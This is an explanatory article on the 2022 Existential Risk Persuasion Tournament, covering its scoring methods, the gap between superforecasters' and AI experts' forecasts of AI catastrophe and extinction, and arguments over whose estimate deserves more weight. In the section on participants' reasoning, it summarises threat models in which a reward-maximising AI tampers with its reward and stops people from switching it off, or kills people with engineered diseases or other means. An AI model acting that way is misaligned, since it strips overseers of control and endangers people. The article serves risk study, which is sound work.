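# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as a test of combining views on AI risk

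## How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a forecasting competition about threats to the survival of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make and use forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were "superforecasters" (generalists with a proven record on short-run questions) and 89 were experts on particular risks. Some later accounts swap the two figures. Participants estimated the probability of catastrophe and extinction from artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and other causes. They explained their reasoning in writing and could earn money by persuading each other. On AI, the two groups finished about as far apart as they began. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was roughly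 eight times the superforecasters'.

A forecaster normally earns trust through outcomes. If she says "70%" on many occasions, anyone can later check whether about 70% of those events happened. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, and most people who made a forecast for 2100 in 2022 will not live to see the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed the methods behind the tournament and described the difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since the questions that organisers can score within a year or so may have little bearing on extinction. They suggested keeping ordinary scoring for short-term questions and supplementing it with "intersubjective" measures, which reward skill at predicting what other good forecasters will say.

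Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at FRI, both helped write the proposal and went on to run the tournament. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the idea dated from 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a much-cited table of his own estimates of existential risk, and COVID-19 had made the danger of pandemics vivid. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey in which a large group of people answered the same carefully worded questions about all these risks.

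### Who took part

The label "superforecaster" comes from an earlier and quite different tournament, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015 for rival teams forecasting world events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the questions as mostly geopolitical, with answers due in between a month and a year. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers and each year promoted the most accurate 1% to an elite group of "super-forecasters", according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014).

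Karger cites research showing that superforecasters stay accurate on short-run questions over time, so luck in one good year does not explain their record. But extinction by 2100 is much further off than the events in that record, and the probabilities involved are often much smaller. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030, for example, was one in a million.

To recruit experts, FRI wrote to people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk or climate change, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. FRI wanted the number of experts in each field to roughly reflect the number of questions about it, so it took more experts on AI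 than on climate change.

Each field had few experts. The AI risk medians in a post Rose Hadshar wrote jointly with FRI are based on 29 or 30 AI experts, depending on the question, and Karger recalled only ten or so nuclear experts. The rest included specialists in the other fields and people who study existential risk in general. Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were willing to join, and did not claim that they represent their fields. Hadshar's post lists 80 superforecasters in its text but 88 in its tables of AI forecasts.

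### Four stages

In the first stage, participants entered their probabilities alone, before seeing anyone else's. In the second, FRI put superforecasters and experts on separate teams. The expert teams mixed all the fields, so an AI researcher might discuss AI with a specialist in nuclear deterrence. Team members read each other's reasoning, argued, and revised their probabilities.

The third stage merged the teams, and superforecasters and experts debated each other directly for the first time. Everyone could then revise their forecasts again. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts, and its members decided whether to revise their own in response. FRI closed the forecasts on 31 October 2022.

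Participants had to submit a numerical forecast and a written rationale at every stage, and each team also wrote up the main arguments its members had made. Karger estimates that the whole record runs to more than five million words. Participants debated on an online platform, mostly through written comments that others might answer days later. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said that, according to his notes, one initial forecast about pandemics had taken him around 90 minutes.

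FRI asked participants for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered them $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants typically spent dozens of hours, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Another commenter under the announcement gave the drop-out rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Karger confirmed that far more experts dropped out, and considered this a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds but a smaller one for the final medians.

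### Questions and definitions

Every participant had to forecast the main risks, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run, and could answer more if they liked. Clancy counts 59 questions, but FRI has also given a total of 172, probably by counting each date separately. Extinction from AI, for example, is one question with three dates, and 59 questions with about three dates each would come close to 172.

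Karger recalled spending about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to the end of the species. Two of them matter throughout:

- A *catastrophe* is the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. With a world population of about eight billion in 2022, that means some 800 million deaths.
- *Extinction* means that humanity dies out or that the population falls below 5,000.

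The AI question was whether AI would cause such an outcome by the given date. The tournament's definition of extinction is slightly looser than the everyday word, since humanity would count as extinct even if a few thousand people survived on an island. Both definitions are narrower than Ord's "existential catastrophe", which covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If AI systems took permanent control and left everyone alive, that would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition but would meet neither of the tournament's.

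The 2022 proposal had a more ambitious plan for the short-run questions. Karger and colleagues wanted forecasters to build "conditional trees", in which an early event splits the future into branches and forecasters give the probability of the later outcome on each branch. They graded the early event with an Evidence Ratio, which is the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches divided by the typical spread of opinion within a branch (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). In their made-up example, forecasters put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 at 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and at 10% if it does not. If forecasters on each branch differed by about 10 percentage points, the ratio would be roughly 3.5. For whether the Red Sox win the World Series, the ratio is about zero because the growth forecast is 15% on either branch.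 The tournament itself included no conditional questions about extinction from AI, though a survey after it ended included a few.

### Rewards for accuracy on questions that resolve soon

For the shorter-run questions, FRI put money in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030 based on a *proper scoring rule*. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Karger and colleagues write as 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible.

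Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. She can report that or something else:

| Reported probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty, given her 30% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening can expect the smallest penalty if she reports 30%, because the penalty is the square of the distance between her report and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the penalty were the distance itself, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting 0%, so she would do best to report 0% even though she wasn't certain.

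The guarantee holds only for someone who wants the best expected score. A competitor who wants to come first may prefer to gamble on extreme forecasts, since a lucky streak is the surest way to win. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* raises this concern about the leader boards of the Good Judgment Project, the contest in which the superforecasters earned their title.

The Brier score also works poorly for very small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 1.96 and one who gave it 0.01% gets 2.00, even though the second thought it a hundred times less likely. Karger and colleagues therefore recommended a logarithmic rule, on which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The two forecasters would get −4.6 and −9.2, and anyone who had given the event 0% would get minus infinity.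 Karger has described the tournament's rule only as "proper", a term that fits both the Brier and logarithmic rules.

### Rewards for forecasts about 2050 and 2100

Promising forecasters ten dollars for being right in 2100 would do little to motivate them, so for questions about years after 2030 FRI used *reciprocal scoring*, which pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In the version that Karger and colleagues proposed, organisers randomly divide elite forecasters into separate teams and each team predicts the other's median forecast, so feedback takes days instead of decades.

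This should produce honest work on the real question. If two capable teams cannot talk to each other, and each expects the other to study the evidence and give its best estimate, then each team's best prediction of the other's answer is its own best estimate from the same evidence. Neither team gains by doing something else while the other keeps doing this, so honest effort is a Nash equilibrium.

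Two teams could also get full marks without doing any work if each expected the other to answer 50% to every question and did the same. Karger and colleagues wanted ground rules that make such shortcuts impractical, and they stressed that a team must not know the other's prior opinions. The choice of whose answers to predict also matters. In Karger's example, someone paid to predict the view of a random person in New York City on a hard question might sensibly answer 50%.

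Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. In a 2021 study, Karger and his co-authors divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-run questions. One group was unpaid and simply gave its predictions, another earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and the third, the reciprocal group, earned money for matching the predictions of superforecasters. Both paid groups were more accurate than the unpaid one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, reports that the reciprocal group was slightly less accurate than the group paid on outcomes, but the difference was not significant. It also notes that the superforecasters were recruited separately, so the experiment did not quite test the method, in which groups predict each other. A second study used outcomes that nobody could observe, so it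 could only demonstrate the procedure. The evidence that reciprocal scoring improves accuracy therefore comes from questions that resolved quickly, where the method is least needed.

The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it can reward an error everyone shares. Suppose the true probability of some disaster is 10%, but all the forecasters believe 1% because they relied on the same mistaken report. Each team predicts that the other will say 1%, and both earn perfect scores. If one forecaster then finds the mistake and privately moves to 10%, but expects the others to go on believing the report, she should still predict 1% for them, because predicting 10% would lose her money. Karger and colleagues conceded that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They wanted researchers to be wary of intersubjective measures and to trust them only where they had reduced noise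 or bias or had helped predict outcomes that people could check.

The tournament eased this problem by departing from the pure method. It asked each participant for three numbers for a long-run risk: a personal forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' forecast and a prediction of the experts'. The forecaster in the example could therefore enter 10% as her own view and 1% for the other two. This created another problem, because only the two predictions earned money. Hadshar describes the tournament's long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is true of the exercise as a whole, but Karger says the personal forecasts were not, and FRI mainly reports those. Participants could not see the forecasts they had to predict, but by the third stage they had spent weeks reading arguments from members of one or both groups.

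### Rewards for persuasion

The tournament's other aim was to find explanations that improve other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues proposed to measure persuasiveness by taking the squared error of each reader's forecast before seeing an explanation, subtracting the squared error afterwards, and averaging over all readers. Writers therefore lose points for persuading readers to make worse forecasts. If a reader goes from 20% to 40% and the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and the writer gains 0.28. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.16 and the writer loses 0.12.

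That calculation needs a known outcome, and the questions about 2100 don't have one yet. FRI gave prizes for good rationales, and its announcement describes bonus payments for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. On the short-run questions, a persuasive mistake would eventually become clear from events, but on extinction, a participant who persuaded others of a mistaken view and correctly predicted that they would accept it could in principle earn the bonus.

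## What the two groups forecast about AI, and how little they moved

By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for most of the other risks.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
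|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |

The AI figures come from Hadshar, and the totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The experts' figure for nuclear extinction comes from a comment on that announcement.

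FRI reported that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Their extinction forecasts differed by 2.6 points for AI and about half a point for nuclear war. As ratios, though, the gaps are almost the same, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Part of the dispute about AI may therefore be a wider dispute about how likely the worst outcomes are. FRI also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks.

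The groups' forecasts were closer where they had some history to guide them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's long commentary on the results, reports that on a question about natural pandemics, the experts gave a chance of 8% by 2100 and the superforecasters 4%, while a few centuries of records suggest roughly 20%. The two groups roughly agreed on global warming.

Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. (FRI asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament because its funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous information.) Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI ranked higher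 for extinction because people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war or a plague, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt them down.

Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to leave almost nobody alive. For AI, the result is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' figure is about 2%. Medians don't strictly combine this way, since the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Still, 18% and 25% are fairly close, so the groups seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all, and much less about whether it would then kill nearly everyone.

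Both groups were below Ord's estimate of 10% for AI, though his figure covers a wider set of outcomes and runs to 2120. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' forecasts were low. The one exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on these risks. They put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total.

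### Earlier dates

For earlier dates the gap is smaller in percentage points but much larger as a multiple:

| AI forecast | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for extinction by 2050 and to about eight by 2100. The superforecasters also expected the danger later, with more than 90% of their extinction risk for the century falling after 2050, compared with a little over 60% of the AI experts'.

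### What the medians hide

The two groups' medians differ much less than the forecasts within each group. In the individual forecasts that FRI published, the highest probability a superforecaster gave for extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some superforecasters entered exactly zero. Half the superforecasters gave probabilities below 0.38%, and these differ by many factors of ten, although they look close together on a chart with an ordinary percentage scale.

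Two of the 29 AI experts gave far lower probabilities than the rest, whose answers were spread fairly evenly between about one in a thousand and near certainty. The AI experts disagreed much more about 2030, with answers spanning about ten orders of magnitude. A group of 15 people who study existential risk in general agreed most about 2100. Their answers differed by a factor of only ten to a hundred, and none of them gave the tiny probabilities common among superforecasters. They also disagreed widely about 2030. FRI also surveyed the public, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, much closer to the AI experts' median than to the superforecasters'.

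The two groups' forecasts overlapped a good deal. Many superforecasters were more worried about AI than many of the AI experts were, so a participant's group is a poor guide to their forecast.

Forecasts also differed with skill at reciprocal scoring. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's forecasts. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. They put catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

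That is weak evidence for the low numbers, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The two groups were also equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who form a small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake lowers a participant's score whether or not their own worry is justified.

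### How little the groups moved

FRI found very little convergence within teams, even though members read each other's reasoning. The third stage put superforecasters and experts on the same teams, but Karger and colleagues concluded that neither group "materially moved" the other in four months of discussion. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, summed up the tournament as one of "minimal convergence", with the largest disagreement on AI.

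Few participants changed their minds about AI or the other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was true "even among the most active participants", so the people who barely took part cannot account for the lack of movement.

Extreme forecasts also persisted. In the first stage, one superforecaster gave a 21.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and at every stage at least one other gave 0%.

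About half the experts dropped out, which could have hidden some movement. If the more sceptical ones left, the experts' median would rise without anyone changing their mind, which could cancel out real movement towards the superforecasters. Comparing the same people's forecasts from stage to stage is safest. But dropouts are unlikely to have hidden a large shift, because the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of eight among people who stayed to the end.

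The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In May 2023 FRI asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most did not. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% about a year later. Metaculus users are self-selected and change over time, so some of the rise may come from new participants.

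In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, and asked them to look for the questions that divided them. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, again, neither group moved substantially towards the other.

### The reasons they wrote down

Hadshar collected the main arguments from the teams' written summaries. Because the later teams mixed superforecasters with experts, the summaries give arguments for low and high forecasts without recording which group made each one. The arguments cover a chain of events in which someone builds a very capable AI, the AI acquires a reason to harm people, people give it power or fail to stop it, and it finds a way to kill most or all of them.

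Participants with low forecasts doubted the first link. Some thought general intelligence would need at least one more scientific breakthrough, not just larger versions of existing systems. They also cited enthusiasts such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose bold predictions of imminent human-level AI had not come true. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster unusually concerned about AI, recalled in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that many fellow superforecasters saw recent progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

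Participants with high forecasts replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted. They cited the language model GPT-3, which could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it, and newer systems that could write code, solve mathematics problems or make pictures. One team argued in its summary that most researchers ten years earlier would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022, so nobody should be confident that general intelligence was still far away.

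The low forecasters saw no reason for an AI to bear people ill will. An AI that wanted resources could find far more of them in space than on Earth, and one that took an interest in human affairs might prefer to control people than to kill them. The high forecasters mainly answered that an AI could have a reason to act against people without bearing them ill will. An AI trained to maximise a reward might find it easier to tamper with the reward signal than to do the task. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or switch it off, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to stop them first, because it would get no more reward once it was switched off. Another argument was that AI might kill people as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

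The teams also disagreed about whether people would keep control. Low forecasters expected governments to regulate AI if it became dangerous and a human to stay in charge of anything as lethal as nuclear weapons. One team saw no military benefit in giving AI control of those weapons, since nuclear warfare already involves delays that make faster decisions pointless. Another argued that armed forces would bring AI into the decision because they want to respond faster to a suspected attack.

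The two groups also disagreed about safety research. Low forecasters saw a growing field that AI itself might help, while high forecasters thought it was falling behind. In support of the latter view, one summary cited a separate forecasting contest in which people had underestimated AI's progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only test related to safety.

The last step, killing almost everyone, produced the most vivid arguments for low forecasts. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people belong to tribes with no contact with the outside world. Low forecasters argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to track such people down than to exterminate the world's raccoons, and that it would also face the armed forces of several nuclear powers. High forecasters suggested that an AI could use engineered diseases,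 self-replicating nanomachines, nuclear war and attacks on supply chains. They added that a very capable AI might invent methods nobody has thought of, and that it might need to succeed only once.

The arguments about remote survivors are good reasons to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but they explain little of the gap between the groups. The AI experts' median was already 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, where a few thousand survivors in the desert make no difference, and only 7.9 times for extinction. If the medians are a fair guide, most of the disagreement must come from earlier steps in the argument: how capable AI will become, whether it will turn against people, and whether they can stop it.

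### When advanced AI would arrive

The superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the experts did. Their median date for an AI passing a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, was 2060, and the experts' was 2045. A much later arrival would leave less time for AI to do harm this century and so lower the superforecasters' estimate of the risk by 2100, but both dates leave at least 40 years. Both groups also thought it likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would exist by 2100. Astral Codex Ten interprets their answers as a chance of about 80%.

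The superforecasters' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive depended heavily on how it was defined. The survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change, and their median probability of that by 2070 was 13%. Their median was 3.75% for "transformative AI", which the survey defined by a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak.

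The superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers when FRI approached the question indirectly. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had built a model that estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. FRI put the superforecasters' forecasts of computing prices, spending and efficiency into her model and kept her other assumptions. The resulting chance of transformative AI by 2070 was about 35%, roughly nine times their direct answer. They may well have rejected Cotra's other assumptions, but the size of the difference is a reason not to rely heavily on any single date.

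The same survey offers a more direct test. It told participants to assume that AGI or transformative AI had arrived by 2070, and then asked for the probability of human extinction. Hadshar compares the answers with the forecasts that the same people had given in the tournament:

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about dates | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
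| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive don't fully explain the gap between the two groups' risk forecasts. When both assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' median forecast was still six times the superforecasters', which was 1%. That 1% was half the experts' median forecast with no date assumed.

The gap narrows to a factor of three with transformative AI, so beliefs about what AI will be able to do and how soon seem to matter. That fits McCluskey's guess that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. It also fits FRI's conclusion, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that the superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting technical progress to slow. The two groups gave very similar forecasts of AI's scores on three standard tests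 in 2030.

The survey's wording makes the exact ratios unreliable, though. The tournament asked whether AI would cause extinction, but the survey, as Hadshar quotes it, asked only for the probability of human extinction given that AGI had arrived. A participant who read that literally would have included nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. The answers of 1% and 6% happen to match the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause in the tournament. Hadshar finds that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecast when they assume AGI, but that increase may partly reflect the change in the question. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because both answered the same question, and their answers were still far apart.

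Participants who agreed on the date of AGI could also disagree about what would follow. The tournament had no question about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the superforecasters gave it only about an even chance of following AGI, and that this would explain their lower estimate of catastrophe even if they were not especially optimistic about making AI safe. The guess relies on forecasts from Metaculus, whose users may think quite differently from the tournament's participants.

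## Whose estimate deserves more weight: three answers

The tournament produced two estimates of the risk of extinction from AI: 0.38% from the superforecasters and 3% from the AI experts. Anyone using these results must choose one, combine them, or find a reason to use neither. Combining them still requires deciding how much weight each group deserves, since even an equal split assumes that the two groups are equally likely to be right. Karger set out the case for each group in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published but would not pick one. Other writers have been more willing to choose, though few defend either group without reservation.

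### Favour the superforecasters

The argument for the lower figure has four steps:

1. Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy. Experts on AI risk, as a group, do not.
2. The record comes from general habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and drawing on many kinds of evidence, and these habits also work on questions about AI in 2100. *(Opponents reject this step.)*
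3. The experts' estimates are probably too high, because people who already fear AI choose to study its dangers and then spend their time with others who agree.
4. So where the two groups disagree, the superforecasters' figure deserves more weight.

The tournament's superforecasters came closest to acting on this view. They spent weeks reading the experts' reasoning but kept their own much lower estimates. The most active defender of their record is Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions. Even so, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment wants superforecasters and experts to work together rather than compete.

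Superforecasters have clearly beaten most of their rivals. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock's summary that teams of ordinary volunteers beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The percentages are reductions in the Brier score, where lower is better. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, by two of Good Judgment's managers, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, adds that the Good Judgment Project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the four other teams in the government's contest.

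These comparisons leave out experts. The popular belief that superforecasters beat experts rests largely on a comparison with US intelligence analysts. In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than analysts who could read secret intercepts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed every study they could find and concluded that people had misunderstood the evidence.

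The study that people usually cite, by Seth Goldstein, of the agency that ran the contest, and his colleagues, covered 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method had an average error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the 0.23 of a prediction market for intelligence analysts. But the project's forecasts came from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. An algorithm combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, among other things, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. When the project's volunteers traded on their own market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Leech and Yagudin infer that part of the 35% came from how the project combined its forecasts and not from who made them.

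Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that nobody has compared superforecasters directly with the analysts, but they offer an indirect comparison. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, which was about as accurate as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. If that result would also have held a year earlier, superforecasters using a market would have beaten analysts using a market, and the method of combining forecasts couldn't explain the difference. This is reasonable evidence, but the questions differed between the two years.

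It is also unclear whether the analysts counted as experts. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a paper on forecasting for governments, pointed out in a comment on the review that analysts specialise while the questions covered the whole world. A specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was an unpublished extension of earlier work, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Leech also found that the "dilettantes" in the main experiment of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own area, although many people remember the book as proof that well-informed generalists match experts.

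Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. The evidence that these forecasters beat experts in the experts' own field is much weaker. The case for preferring the superforecasters on AI therefore depends heavily on the claim that the experts are biased.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain how that bias could arise, although they don't favour the superforecasters either. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear it will end badly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the smaller community that works on AI safety as an echo chamber, where a high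 estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment.

This kind of selection can be strong. Suppose 1,000 researchers look into the dangers of AI and 100 become worried. If half of the worried ones go to work on AI safety and 1% of the others do, the field will have 50 worried people and nine unworried ones. About 85% of the field will then be worried, compared with 10% of everyone who looked into it. Selection may also affect the arguments, since worried people have more reason to look for new arguments that AI is dangerous and to pass them on.

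This makes agreement within the field weak evidence that the 100 worried researchers are right, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. The tournament's AI experts were also a broader group than AI safety researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, both the experts' and the forecasters' figures may be too high.

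A better argument for the superforecasters, independent of the experts' motives, is that extinction from AI depends partly on how governments, companies and armies behave, and superforecasters earned their title on questions of that sort. Karger told Rodriguez in an interview that the two groups were fairly close on many measures of AI progress. He thought their real disagreement was about whether regulators would intervene and whether progress would lead to danger.

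### Favour the experts

People who prefer the higher figure start from the novelty of AI:

1. An AI that could make plans and outwit people would be unlike any earlier technology, so the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to it.
2. A forecaster must therefore reason from technical facts, such as how far current methods can go and whether engineers can control what a trained system tries to do.
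3. The people who know those facts best also give the best estimates of extinction risk. *(Opponents reject this step.)*
4. A record on questions that stay open for months says too little about 2100 to outweigh that knowledge.

Karger presents this as the natural view for someone who thinks AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. He told Rodriguez that superforecasters have proved themselves in "regular times", and that these may not be regular times. Leech and Yagudin leaned the same way a few months before the tournament, with 40% confidence. They argued that predicting how AI will improve as developers make it larger requires an understanding of machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. They wanted machine-learning specialists who enjoy forecasting, but would still have chosen among them by performance rather than credentials.

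The tournament offers some evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every danger. Experts put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at 0.004%, and superforecasters gave almost the same figure. Scientists have good data on how often asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups could start from the same base rate. Karger concluded that general pessimism doesn't explain the experts' higher figures for AI and nuclear war. But we can't tell from agreement on a question with good data which group is wrong on questions without it.

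The two ways of thinking lead to different answers about economic growth. The AI experts estimated a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters estimated 2% to 3%. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast, so anyone who starts from history will give a low number. Someone who expects AI to do most human work, including research, has a reason to set that history aside.

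But the same answers also count against the claim that technical knowledge is what matters. If the superforecasters went wrong because they didn't understand the technology, the groups should have disagreed most about what it would be able to do. They disagreed much less about that than about what AI would do to the economy and to human survival, where a background in machine learning is less obviously useful. For example, the experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

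The experts may also have lacked the knowledge this argument depends on. McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster, wrote that he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so his impression may not hold for the rest.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote one of the best-known responses to the results, and his final estimate was further from the superforecasters' than the experts' was. He had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He found no easy reason to dismiss the tournament. Most of the rewards were for things other than forecasting extinction, and both groups gave sensible answers on questions where they had history to go on. He thought it mattered little that the tournament took place before ChatGPT, since most participants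 already expected AGI by 2100. He concluded that capable people really did disagree.

Alexander then asked whether he had to change his own mind. He could listen to the experts and superforecasters, think again, and report whatever he still believed. Or he could defer to them, since he thinks badly of people who reject expert opinion on vaccines. He compromised and moved to between 20% and 25%. He went no further because he already knew the sceptical arguments in McCluskey's account and thought they were poor. He also joked that he was following the example of the experts and superforecasters, who had refused to defer to each other.

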